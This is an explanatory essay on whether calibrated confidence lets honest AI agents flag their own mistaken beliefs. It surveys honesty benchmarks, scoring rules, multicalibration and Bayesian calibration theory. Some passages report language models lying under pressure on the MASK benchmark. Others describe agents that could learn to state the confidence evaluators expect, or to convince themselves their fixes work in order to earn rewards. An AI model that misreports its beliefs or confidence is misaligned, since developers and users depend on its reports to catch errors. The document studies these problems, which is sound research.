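# Whether calibrated uncertainty lets honest AI agents flag their own unreliable beliefs

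## What is the hope, and what must be true for it to hold?

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running programs, searching the web and sending messages. The people who rely on an agent learn much of what it did from its own reports, so research on AI honesty aims at agents whose reports match what they believe. An honest agent can still be wrong. Its *world model*, meaning its beliefs about how things are and what its actions will do, may contain errors, and it will pass them on sincerely. One hope is that calibration will help people catch these errors. An agent is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. If a calibrated agent is also honest, the idea is that it will report low confidence where its world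 model is weak, and someone can check before any harm is done.

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent finds a function that resends a payment request when no reply arrives, and adds a check that keeps a record of each order for thirty seconds and blocks repeats. It runs the test suite, every test passes, and it reports that the bug is fixed. But the tests use a simulated payment server that replies at once. The real server sometimes takes a minute, and by then the record has expired, so the shop still charges some customers twice.

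The agent made an honest error here. It would have lied if it had seen a late reply slip past the check and reported success anyway. It could also have made the same error but warned the developer that it had tested only against a simulation and gave the fix a 60% chance of working in production. The code is equally broken in all three cases, but only the warning gives the developer a reason to try the real server before release.

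Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure lying and error separately. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made so that the receiver will take it as true, and inaccuracy as a false belief. Each of their 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, and its answer counts as its statement. The researchers also ask the same question three times in neutral prompts, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they disagree, the model is treated as having no belief on the matter, so it cannot lie about it. The benchmark measures honesty by comparing the model's statement with its belief, and accuracy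 by comparing its belief with the known answer.

Across the 27 models tested on MASK, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Lying rates ranged from 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date. The negative correlation may also be due in large part to how each company fine-tuned its models, which is roughly Ren and colleagues' interpretation. The method is still useful because it shows that a model can become more accurate and less honest. But MASK treats a belief as either held or absent, with no degrees in between, so it does not cover errors that a model flags as uncertain.

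### How calibration became part of honesty

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They say an honest AI should give accurate information and be calibrated, for example by being right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. They also want the AI to be honest about its own capabilities and knowledge, and add that imitating "a seemingly humble and honest expert" is not enough. This matters because language models learn from human text. A hedge copied from a human expert reflects what that expert did not know, and the model may have entirely different gaps in its knowledge.

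Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, cut the concepts more finely. A system is *honest* if it believes whatever it states, *undeluded* if whatever it believes is true, and *truthful* if whatever it states is true:

- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)

The first two implications together entail the third, that an honest and undeluded system is truthful. The coding agent met the condition for honesty but not the one for being undeluded. Calibration is not part of these definitions. Evans and colleagues list it under "broad truthfulness", a looser ideal that also includes not misleading people with true statements. Their narrower sense of honesty is more useful here because it leaves open whether an honest agent is well calibrated. They think full honesty may be achievable, whereas nobody can expect a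 system to have no false beliefs. On this view, calibration is a fallback, because an agent that cannot avoid false beliefs might at least hold them with low confidence.

Evans and colleagues also doubted that honesty alone makes a good standard. If training rewards a false statement and penalises lying, a system can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the falsehood. A coding agent that is rewarded for reporting success and penalised for lying has an incentive to be easily convinced that its fixes work. They preferred a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A claim that is more likely true than not can still breach that standard if its wording suggests far more confidence than it deserves.

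Developers now write something like this into their instructions for models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the assistant should be "forthright with the user about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities ...". As a rule of thumb, it should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The document ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore makes a wrong answer less bad, though still worse than no answer, and makes a right answer less good.

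One example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* concerns MD5 hashes, the fixed-length fingerprints that a standard algorithm computes from a piece of text. The model may give the hash of "hello" from memory because it is all over the web, but for "gremlin", whose hash is not, it should admit that it is unsure and recommend a tool. A wrong hash introduced by "I believe" counts as a violation, and a wrong hash with no qualifier is a worse one. The two questions look alike to the user, but the model has to know which of its apparent memories is real, and the hope is that models can do this for their beliefs in general. The *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour, which is not evidence that models achieve it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

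### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the hope is an argument that needs five things to be true.

1. The agent reports the confidence it really has. This fails if the agent has learned to sound surer, or more modest, than it is.
2. That confidence matches frequencies. This fails if, say, only 60% of the claims it makes at 90% confidence are true.
3. Confidence is lower where the agent's beliefs are wrong. This fails if the agent is about as sure of its false beliefs as of its true ones.
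4. All of this stays true in the conditions of use. This fails if real tasks differ from the test cases in a way that makes the agent less often right without making it less sure.
5. Someone or something acts on the warning. This fails if the report of low confidence reaches nobody, or if so many arrive that people stop reading them.

If all five conditions hold, errors tend to come with a *flag*, a report of low confidence that leads the agent to abstain, check or ask a person. The argument depends most on ruling out *confident false beliefs*, because an agent would report these honestly but without a flag.

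The premise that an AI is sincere needs scrutiny, although it is the one people most readily grant when they talk of "honest AI". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. In the paper's running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can check its answers about those three, but nobody measures sunshine, so no feedback can depend on it directly. An agent that always gives its own best guess earns the same reward as one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true, as long as the evaluators are right. The rewards therefore provide no basis for selecting the honest agent. The two agents may later give different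 answers to questions where the evaluators would be mistaken.

Evaluators cannot observe an agent's confidence directly either, so an agent might likewise learn to report the confidence that its evaluators would find fitting. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that training usually goes wrong, and it does not cover methods that examine the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues also apply it to non-agentic designs such as the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

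### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose the coding agent fixes ten bugs and gives each fix a probability of working, and the developer later finds out which fixes worked.

| Fix | Confidence | Worked? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| 6 | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
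| 7 | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 8 | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 9 | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| 10 | 50% | no | 0.25 |

To check calibration, group the forecasts by confidence and compare each group with its success rate. At 90% confidence three fixes in four worked, or 75%. At 70% confidence half of them worked, and at 50% confidence half did too. The agent is overconfident in the upper two groups and exactly right in the lowest. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its share of the forecasts:

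ECE = 0.4 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.50| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0.14

Ten forecasts are far too few to judge whether an agent is calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated agent that made four claims with 90% confidence would get at least one wrong about a third of the time.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a fix that worked and 0 for one that failed. Lower is better. The last column sums to 2.50, so the score is 0.25, which is just what the agent would have got by answering 50% every time. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster optimises its expected score by reporting its true probability. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

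p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest when q = p. Shading the report in either direction costs something.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a random pair of one fix that worked and one that failed, the AUROC is the chance that the agent was more confident in the one that worked, with ties counting half. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The working fix has the higher confidence in 11 of them and ties in 8, so the AUROC is (11 + 4)/24, or about 0.63. Random confidences would score 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination scores 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged while ruining the agent's calibration.

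A second agent that gave every one of these fixes 60% would have an ECE of zero, because six in ten worked. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly better than the first agent's. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and its confidence would be useless for deciding which fixes to check. The first agent's confidence is useful for this despite its worse calibration. A developer who checks every fix it rates below 80% looks at six fixes and catches three of the four failures, though fix 4 still goes out to customers.

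All these figures describe an agent on one set of cases. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases on which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Friedl and colleagues represent it as a change in the probability distribution of some variables in the environment. In their weather example, temperatures at home follow a normal distribution with mean 10°C and standard deviation 5°C, while reports from hotter countries have mean 20°C and standard deviation 4°C. A forecaster who knows only the home climate will give a reading below 20°C a probability of about 98%. That forecast is right about 98% of the time at home but only half the time in the hotter countries. The forecaster is still sincere, but doesn't know that the forecast has become unreliable.

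In another version of the example, the station's wind gauge jams and always shows still air. The agent learns of the fault and, if it is capable, stops relying on the gauge. An agent that never learned of the fault would keep reporting still air, with the same confidence that was justified when the gauge worked. The shop's coding agent was in much the same position. A clean test run may well be good evidence on projects whose tests resemble real use, but this project's tests did not.

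### Where the number comes from

In the table, we assumed the agent's confidence was known. With a language model, researchers have to extract it, and they have four main ways to do so.

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model states a probability in words or figures, called its *verbalised confidence*, and this works on any system that produces text. But training can shape this answer like any other output. OpenAI also tells its models to avoid percentages unless a user or developer requests them, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". To compute an ECE from such phrases, someone must first decide what probability each one stands for.

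A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and then choosing one. On a yes-or-no question, a researcher can read the probability of "yes" directly. Longer answers are harder because the model spreads its probability over many wordings of the same claim, so a low probability for one sentence may reflect only uncertainty about phrasing. A common workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true". These methods require the model's token probabilities, which a user of a commercial product may not be able to see.

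Repeated sampling needs no such access. The researcher asks the model the same question, say, twenty times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's *output consistency*. This takes twenty times as much compute as a single answer, and it can't detect a settled misconception, because the model will repeat it all twenty times. MASK's neutral prompts are a small version of the method. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which makes it easier to attribute beliefs to them but doesn't show that those beliefs are true.

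The last method estimates confidence from the model's *activations*, the numbers its internal layers compute as it processes text, rather than from its answers. Researchers record the activations as the model responds to questions with known answers, then train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict from them whether the response is right. The probe's output on a new question serves as a confidence. A probe could in principle detect doubt that the model does not express, which makes it attractive when the model's sincerity is in question. But it requires access to the model's internals, and because it learns from labelled examples, it is subject to distribution shift like the other methods.

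These methods can disagree, and it is then not obvious which figure is the agent's real confidence. Suppose the coding agent states 95% confidence that the resend function causes the double charges, but blames that function in only eleven of twenty samples. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing to an AI system the beliefs that predict its behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. By that test, the developer can judge the 95% by what the agent does next. If it releases the fix without another look, the 95% was probably sincere. If it first adds logging to two other functions, it should have stated a lower number.

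## Does good calibration mean low confidence where the beliefs are wrong?

A well-calibrated agent can still be confident in false beliefs, because calibration determines how often claims at a given confidence level are true, not which ones are false.

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gives every answer 80% confidence. Half the questions ask for the capitals of US states, and it gets 99% of these right. The other half ask for citations to the academic literature, and it gets 61% of these right. That makes 495 + 305 = 800 right answers, so the assistant is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But 195 of its 200 errors are in the citations, which have the same 80% confidence as the capitals, so someone who checks only answers below 80% won't check any of them.

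The figures are invented, but the two topics come from Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, who use them to show how overconfidence on one topic and underconfidence on another can cancel out. Write f(X) for the confidence in an answer X, and Y = 1 if the answer is right. Calibration then requires that

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every confidence p that the assistant uses. The condition sorts answers only by the number the assistant gave them, so an assistant that always gives the same number has just one group to get right. Ideally each answer would carry its own correct probability. Detommaso and colleagues see two obstacles to this. Once the question and answer are fixed, the answer is simply right or wrong, so it is unclear what the probability would refer to. And no one could learn such a function in general without seeing every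 possible question.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, notes that a forecaster that always predicts the average rate is perfectly calibrated. The ideal forecaster, which knows the true probability in every case, is also perfectly calibrated. Two calibrated forecasters can give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain, because each number is an average over a different set of days. When a calibrated agent is 80% confident in a belief, the 80% is therefore an average over all the cases that the agent groups with that belief.

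That is still useful. Gopalan and Hu show that a person with no other information does best by treating a calibrated forecast as the true probability. Suppose it takes one minute to check an answer and four minutes to repair the damage from an uncaught error. An unchecked 80% answer then leads to an average of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 minutes of repairs, so the user is right to check nothing, and repairs take 800 minutes in total. Now take a second perfectly calibrated assistant that gets the same questions right but gives the capitals 99% and the citations 61%. An unchecked citation now leads to an average of 0.39 × 4 = 1.56 minutes of repairs, so the user checks all 500 citations and none of the capitals. The total time spent on checks and repairs falls to 520 minutes.

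### The part of the Brier score that measures the power to flag

The Brier score does separate these two assistants, and it splits into parts that show why. A. H. Murphy derived the split in 1973, building on work by F. Sanders, and Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, gives it in compact form. With F for the forecast and Y for the outcome,

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

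- Uncertainty = Var(Y)
- Resolution = Var(E[Y | F])
- Reliability = E[(F − E[Y | F])²]

Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right. If 80% are right, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Reliability is the squared gap between each level of confidence and the success rate at that level, averaged over the answers. Despite its name, a higher value means worse calibration. Resolution is the variance of the success rate across the levels of confidence. It is high when the answers at one level are mostly right and those at another are mostly wrong.

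Here are the scores for the two assistants, a third assistant that assigns the second one's confidence levels to the wrong topics, and the coding agent from the earlier example with ten bug fixes.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for everything | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 99% for capitals, 61% for citations | 0.160 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.124 |
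| 61% for capitals, 99% for citations | 0.160 | 0.036 | 0.144 | 0.268 |
| Coding agent, ten fixes | 0.240 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.250 |

An assistant needs resolution to flag its errors, because without it no confidence threshold can separate them from its other answers. Resolution is not quite sufficient, as the third row shows, because it ignores which group has the higher confidence. An assistant that is more confident where it is less accurate has the same resolution as one with the two confidence levels swapped, and only the reliability term distinguishes them. Anyone with a record of past answers can easily correct this fault by relabelling 61% as 99% and 99% as 61%.

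Recalibration cannot increase resolution, however. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the decomposition from the Brier score to every strictly proper score, and proves that if one forecast is a function of another, it has at most the same resolution. A recalibrated forecast is a function of the original, since recalibration maps each old confidence to a new one. If an assistant says 95% for everything, recalibration could bring it down to 80% for everything, but could not make it less confident in its wrong beliefs than in its right ones.

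The coding agent gave four fixes a 90% chance of success, four 70% and two 50%, and the success rates were 75%, 50% and 50%. Its reliability term is therefore 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.025, which is larger than its resolution. By the standard in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), its forecasts are not "useful", because always predicting the average would score better. But a developer could still use them to find three of the four failures, by checking the six fixes rated 70% or 50%. If the developer reads 90% as 75% and 70% as 50%, the reliability term falls to zero and the score improves from 0.250 to 0.225, while the resolution stays the same.

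The second assistant is also far from ideal. Resolution is highest, and equal to uncertainty, when every level of confidence contains only right answers or only wrong ones. This assistant reaches less than a quarter of that maximum because it assigns lower confidence to citations in general without distinguishing the false ones from the true ones, so its user has to check 500 answers to find 195 errors.

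### Rare failures in an unfamiliar domain

High accuracy makes the problem harder to notice. An agent that takes 10,000 actions at 99.9% confidence should fail ten times if it is calibrated. Suppose that 20 of those actions are database migrations, which the agent has rarely done before, and that all ten failures are among them. The agent then fails at half of its migrations while reporting 99.9% confidence in each, yet it is still perfectly calibrated over the 10,000 actions.

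This barely affects the Brier score, which is about 0.0010 for the agent as described and would be 0.0005 if the agent had assigned 50% confidence to its migrations and 100% to everything else. Random spot checks don't help much either, because an auditor who examines 500 of the actions has about a 60% chance of finding no failures.

Gopalan and Hu give a medical version, in which a model predicts the risk of a disease accurately over the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history. These patients are few, so the overall calibration error stays small, but nobody should rely on the model's predictions for them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a method that outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the truth, say, 90% of the time. That rate is an average and can vary widely between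 kinds of case, but some applied papers misread it and describe the result as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty.

### Calibration within groups

The natural response is to demand calibration for capitals, for citations and for migrations separately. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a standard of fairness between demographic groups, makes this demand for a whole collection of groups G at once:

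P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, g(X) = 1) = p for every confidence p and every group g in G

Here g(X) = 1 means the case belongs to group g. Groups may overlap, so one question can count as both mathematics and high-school level. Ordinary calibration is the special case with a single group that contains everything. The assistant that says 80% for everything passes the ordinary test but fails once "citations" is one of the groups, because the left-hand side is 0.61 for that group.

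No real system meets the condition exactly, so Detommaso and colleagues allow a tolerance α. Let Δ be the bias within a group at a given confidence, meaning the success rate minus the confidence. The system passes if, for every group,

P(g) × (average of Δ² within g) < α

where P(g) is the group's share of all cases. That share matters a great deal for rare failures. The migrations are 0.2% of the agent's actions and have a bias of about −0.5, so the left-hand side is 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.0005. An agent could pass at α = 0.001 and still fail at half of its migrations. Catching the problem takes a stricter tolerance or a separate test of migrations, and either way someone needs enough migrations with known outcomes.

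A simple algorithm can repair a system that fails the test. It finds the combination of group and confidence with the largest weighted error, shifts the confidence there by the bias, rounds the result to a grid and repeats. It stops after fewer than 4/α² rounds and improves the Brier score in the process. Applied to the first assistant, it would lower the confidence for citations from 80% to 61% and raise the confidence for capitals to 99%, up to rounding, which would make it the same as the second assistant. The resolution comes from the group labels, which the original confidence did not contain.

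For language models, the hard part is finding the groups. In fairness research, groups often come from columns in a table, such as sex or age, but prompts have no such labels. Detommaso and colleagues tried two ways to group prompts. One is to cluster them by the similarity of their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The other is to ask the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. They tested both on four small open models from 2022 and 2023 and six question-answering datasets. The starting confidence was the probability the model gave to "True" when judging its own answer.

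The corrected scores were much better than the raw ones. On law questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the average squared bias fell from 0.126 to 0.0085, although the algorithm received only the model's own annotations and not the benchmark's topic labels. But most of the gain did not depend on groups, since a two-parameter rescaling of all the scores lowered the bias to 0.0096. Over the whole of MMLU, the Brier score was 0.305 for the raw scores, 0.228 after rescaling and 0.225 after multicalibration with clusters. Perhaps these groups did not closely match which questions the models could answer correctly.

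More groups also mean fewer examples in each. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, the original multicalibration algorithm overfitted and scored worse (0.305) than ordinary recalibration without groups (0.204). Detommaso and colleagues had to use larger bins and early stopping to make it competitive. Their guarantee covers only prompts like those in the calibration data.

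*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) points out that if every possible input has its own group, a multicalibrated predictor must be *Bayes optimal*, meaning it gives the best forecast anyone could make from the input. Nobody has the data for that, so someone has to choose the groups, and errors can stay hidden in any group left out. Unfamiliar domains are especially likely to be left out.

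### When a second predictor can find the first one's errors

Another idea is to leave the agent's confidence alone and train a separate model to predict where the agent will go wrong. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves when this can work.

A model that reports confidence p implicitly estimates its own Brier loss as p(1 − p), the expected loss if p is the true probability. For the assistant that reports 80% for everything, this estimate is 0.16 on each answer. Gollakota and colleagues use this self-estimate as the baseline. The separate predictor has an *advantage* if it predicts the actual losses with a smaller mean squared error than the self-estimate does.

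For the Brier loss, the argument rests on one identity, which holds because Y is either 0 or 1:

(Y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(Y − p)

The left-hand side is the amount by which the actual loss exceeds the model's own estimate. The right-hand side is the model's error, Y − p, multiplied by a number that anyone can compute from p. To beat the self-estimate, a predictor must therefore have some information about Y − p. In other words, it must have found cases in which the model is systematically too confident or not confident enough, and this is a failure of multicalibration. The argument also runs in reverse, since anyone who knows of such cases can use them to improve on the self-estimate. The theorem puts bounds on both directions:

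½ × (largest advantage) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage)

The multicalibration error here is the largest correlation between Y − p and any function in a set of weighting functions. These functions generalise groups by letting a case count partly or negatively. Each class of loss predictors has a matching class of weighting functions. The upper bound requires the class of loss predictors to also include mixtures of its members with the self-estimate.

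In the example, a predictor given the topic would estimate a loss of 0.046 on each capital and 0.274 on each citation. Both figures differ by 0.114 from the assistant's own estimate of 0.16, so the predictor's advantage is 0.114², or about 0.013. It would have no advantage over the second assistant, whose confidence already reflects the topic.

This gives "a model knows what it doesn't know" a precise meaning, relative to a class of groups. If a model is multicalibrated over every group that can be computed from its inputs, no second predictor using the same inputs can predict the model's losses better than its own confidence does. If a probe on the model's activations beats that confidence, the confidence left out something the model had computed. Gollakota and colleagues draw this conclusion for networks with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for its expected loss. The second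 output may help during training, but if it still predicts losses clearly better than the model's own confidence when training ends, the prediction could be improved.

A predictor with extra information can still identify where a multicalibrated model is likely to be wrong. In the paper's example, a model that screens X-rays is multicalibrated over everything in the images, but a hospital that also has the patient's history can predict where the model will fail. Similarly, even if an honest agent is multicalibrated over every group it can pick out, 1% of the claims it makes with 99% confidence will be false, and nothing available to the agent distinguishes those from the rest. It cannot flag them by examining itself more carefully. Someone has to bring in new information, such as the result of a test against the real payment server.

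A model can also predict its own loss accurately without being well informed. At p = ½ the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so the Brier loss is ¼ whatever the outcome. A model that answers 50% to everything therefore predicts its loss perfectly, even if nine in ten of its answers are right. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions, each of which is unaffected by the outcome at a different confidence level.

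They tested the correspondence on two datasets, about credit defaults and bank marketing, with six kinds of model and four kinds of loss predictor. The loss predictor's advantage grew with the model's multicalibration error. For well-calibrated models, the advantage was negligible, even within subgroups. None of the models tested were language models, but the theorem covers any forecast of a yes-or-no outcome, including whether an answer is right.

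### Chance and ignorance

Low confidence can reflect chance, which statisticians call *aleatoric* uncertainty, or ignorance, which they call *epistemic* uncertainty. A model may give a coin a 50% chance of heads because it has learned that the coin is fair. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model may instead be unable to tell apart coins with opposite biases. For example, one box might hold only fair coins, while in another, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, with no visible difference. A model that assigns every coin a 50% chance of heads is calibrated on both boxes.

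If q is a coin's true chance of heads and m is the average of q over the coins that the model cannot tell apart, the total uncertainty splits in two, in a formula that *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) states for yes-or-no outcomes:

m(1 − m) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The first term on the right comes from chance and the second from ignorance. This gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 for the fair coins and 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 for the biased coins.

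The right response to a flag depends on whether the uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance. If the coding agent gives its fix a 60% chance because the payment server fails at random, reading more code won't help, and the developer needs a design that tolerates failures. If the agent says 60% because it never looked up the server's response time, somebody can look it up. On a factual question with one right answer, all the uncertainty is ignorance. When there are several right answers, a model may vary its answer without being ignorant, but common measures of confidence don't distinguish that variation from ignorance. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested 15 methods on 12,000 factual questions. As the number of correct answers rose, the models were right more often, but their estimated confidence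 fell.

A model cannot learn the distinction from one outcome per case. If someone tosses every coin once, about half the tosses in each box come up heads, and no amount of such data shows which box holds the biased coins. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about X-rays that a model gives a 50% chance of needing a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, and with one label per scan the data look the same either way.

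With two independent tosses of each coin, the boxes come apart:

| Two tosses | Fair coins | Biased coins |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 41% |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 9% |
| Tails, heads | 25% | 9% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 41% |

Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict two outcomes and let it "cheat" by seeing the first before it predicts the second. For a fair coin, seeing the first toss leaves the forecast for the second at 50%. For a coin from the other box, a first toss of heads raises the forecast to 82%. Multiplying this rise by the original forecast gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.50) = 0.16, which is the part of the uncertainty due to ignorance. The paper's title refers to the fact that an expert gains nothing by peeking at someone else's answer.

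They prove that a model is calibrated on pairs if and only if it is *second-order calibrated*, meaning that it gives both the average of the true probabilities among the cases it cannot tell apart and how much they vary around that average. This guarantees, for example, that if such a model predicts a 50% chance of heads and puts the variance due to ignorance at 0.0005 or less, at least 95% of the coins with those estimates have a true chance of heads between 40% and 60%.

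The two outcomes must be independent. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, extend the method to numerical predictions and show that if someone enters each single outcome twice, the model recovers only the total uncertainty. With the coins, every pair would match, and the estimate of ignorance would be 0.25 for both boxes.

In experiments, models trained on pairs estimated their own error better than the usual alternatives did. Johnson and colleagues used small photographs that more than 50 people each had labelled, and asked models to predict how the labels would be distributed. An ensemble of eight networks, which estimates ignorance from the disagreement among its members, had an average variance of 0.014, but its actual squared error was 0.053. The best model trained on pairs estimated its error at 0.054, and the actual figure was 0.052.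 When the researchers scrambled part of each image and added extra classes, the ensemble's variance was still 0.014, but its error rose to 0.148. The pair-trained model estimated 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

In another of their experiments, an agent had to cross a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. It learned from experts who always knew where the patch was, but it could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, copying the experts could lead the agent straight onto it. The pair-based measure gave low confidence to the risky routes, and the agent took the safe way round. This is the hoped-for result, though it comes from a tiny grid world with plenty of expert demonstrations.

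Pairs of outcomes are often unavailable. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen once per patient, and many of an agent's actions also happen only once. Nobody can release the same payment fix twice under the same conditions to see whether the results agree. Sampling the agent's answer twice is no substitute, because both samples come from the model rather than the world. Second-order calibration also holds only on average. If the agent with the failing migrations cannot tell them from its other work, it can report a variance of 0.0005 for all 10,000 actions and be second-order calibrated without identifying the twenty migrations.

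Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test called *epistemic calibration* that needs only single outcomes. It applies to models that output a spread of probabilities, such as ensembles. Take two sets of cases with an average forecast of 70%. In the first set all the members say 70%, and in the second they range from 40% to 100%. If the sets are equally large, ordinary calibration allows success rates of 90% in one and 50% in the other. Epistemic calibration requires 70% in both. In symbols, if Ψ is the whole spread of forecasts that the model Π gives to a case,

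P(Y = 1 | Π(X) = Ψ) = mean of Ψ

Hoarau proves that if a model passes this test, its spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives, so disagreement among the members is useless as an extra flag for errors. The result resembles that of Gollakota and colleagues, with the spread of forecasts in place of the groups. The test is weaker than second-order calibration. An ensemble would pass it if every member gave a forecast of 50% for the coins with hidden biases, even though its spread would not reflect any ignorance of those biases.

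In Hoarau's experiments, methods with similar accuracy differed considerably in epistemic calibration. Bayesian logistic regression averages over many possible straight boundaries between two classes. Its epistemic calibration was almost perfect on artificial data for which a straight boundary is correct. On features drawn from photographs, for which a straight boundary is not correct, it did worse than every other method suited to the test except random forests.

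## Can an ideal Bayesian reasoner be confidently wrong?

An ideal Bayesian reasoner can hold confident false beliefs, and it will also be certain that it is well calibrated. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis it considers. As evidence comes in, it uses Bayes's rule to update these probabilities, and the result is called the *posterior*. An ideal reasoner never makes a mistake in this calculation. No real agent is this good, so better reasoning alone won't get rid of confident false beliefs.

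### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, imagines a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day, every day without end. The forecaster is *coherent*: all its forecasts come from a single probability distribution Π over everything it might ever observe, and each evening it takes account of everything it has seen so far. Someone then picks a test set of days, using any rule that depends only on what the forecaster knows the evening before. Let r be the share of test days so far on which it rained, and f the average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that if the test set never ends,

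r − f → 0 with probability 1 according to Π

If the test set is the days with a forecast close to 30%, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run. The test set could also be every Monday, or every day after a storm. The forecaster therefore expects to be calibrated within every group of days it can pick out in advance, which is much stronger than being calibrated on average.

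The proof treats the forecaster's errors as winnings in a fair game. Let Z be the error on a test day, meaning 1 minus the forecast if it rains and 0 minus the forecast if it doesn't. According to Π, the expected error is zero given everything the forecaster knew the evening before. Now divide the error on the nth test day by n and add up the results:

U = Z₁ + Z₂/2 + Z₃/3 + …

Each error has a variance of at most ¼, and errors on different days are uncorrelated. The expected square of U is therefore at most ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, however many days go by. U is a *martingale*, the running total of a fair game, and a martingale whose variance stays bounded converges to a limit. A standard lemma says that if this weighted sum converges, the plain average of the errors, which is r − f, tends to zero.

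Every expectation in this proof is taken under Π, so the theorem describes what the forecaster believes about its own record, not what the record will be. In a comment printed with the article, Joseph Kadane pointed out that someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent. By the theorem, this person is also certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within days.

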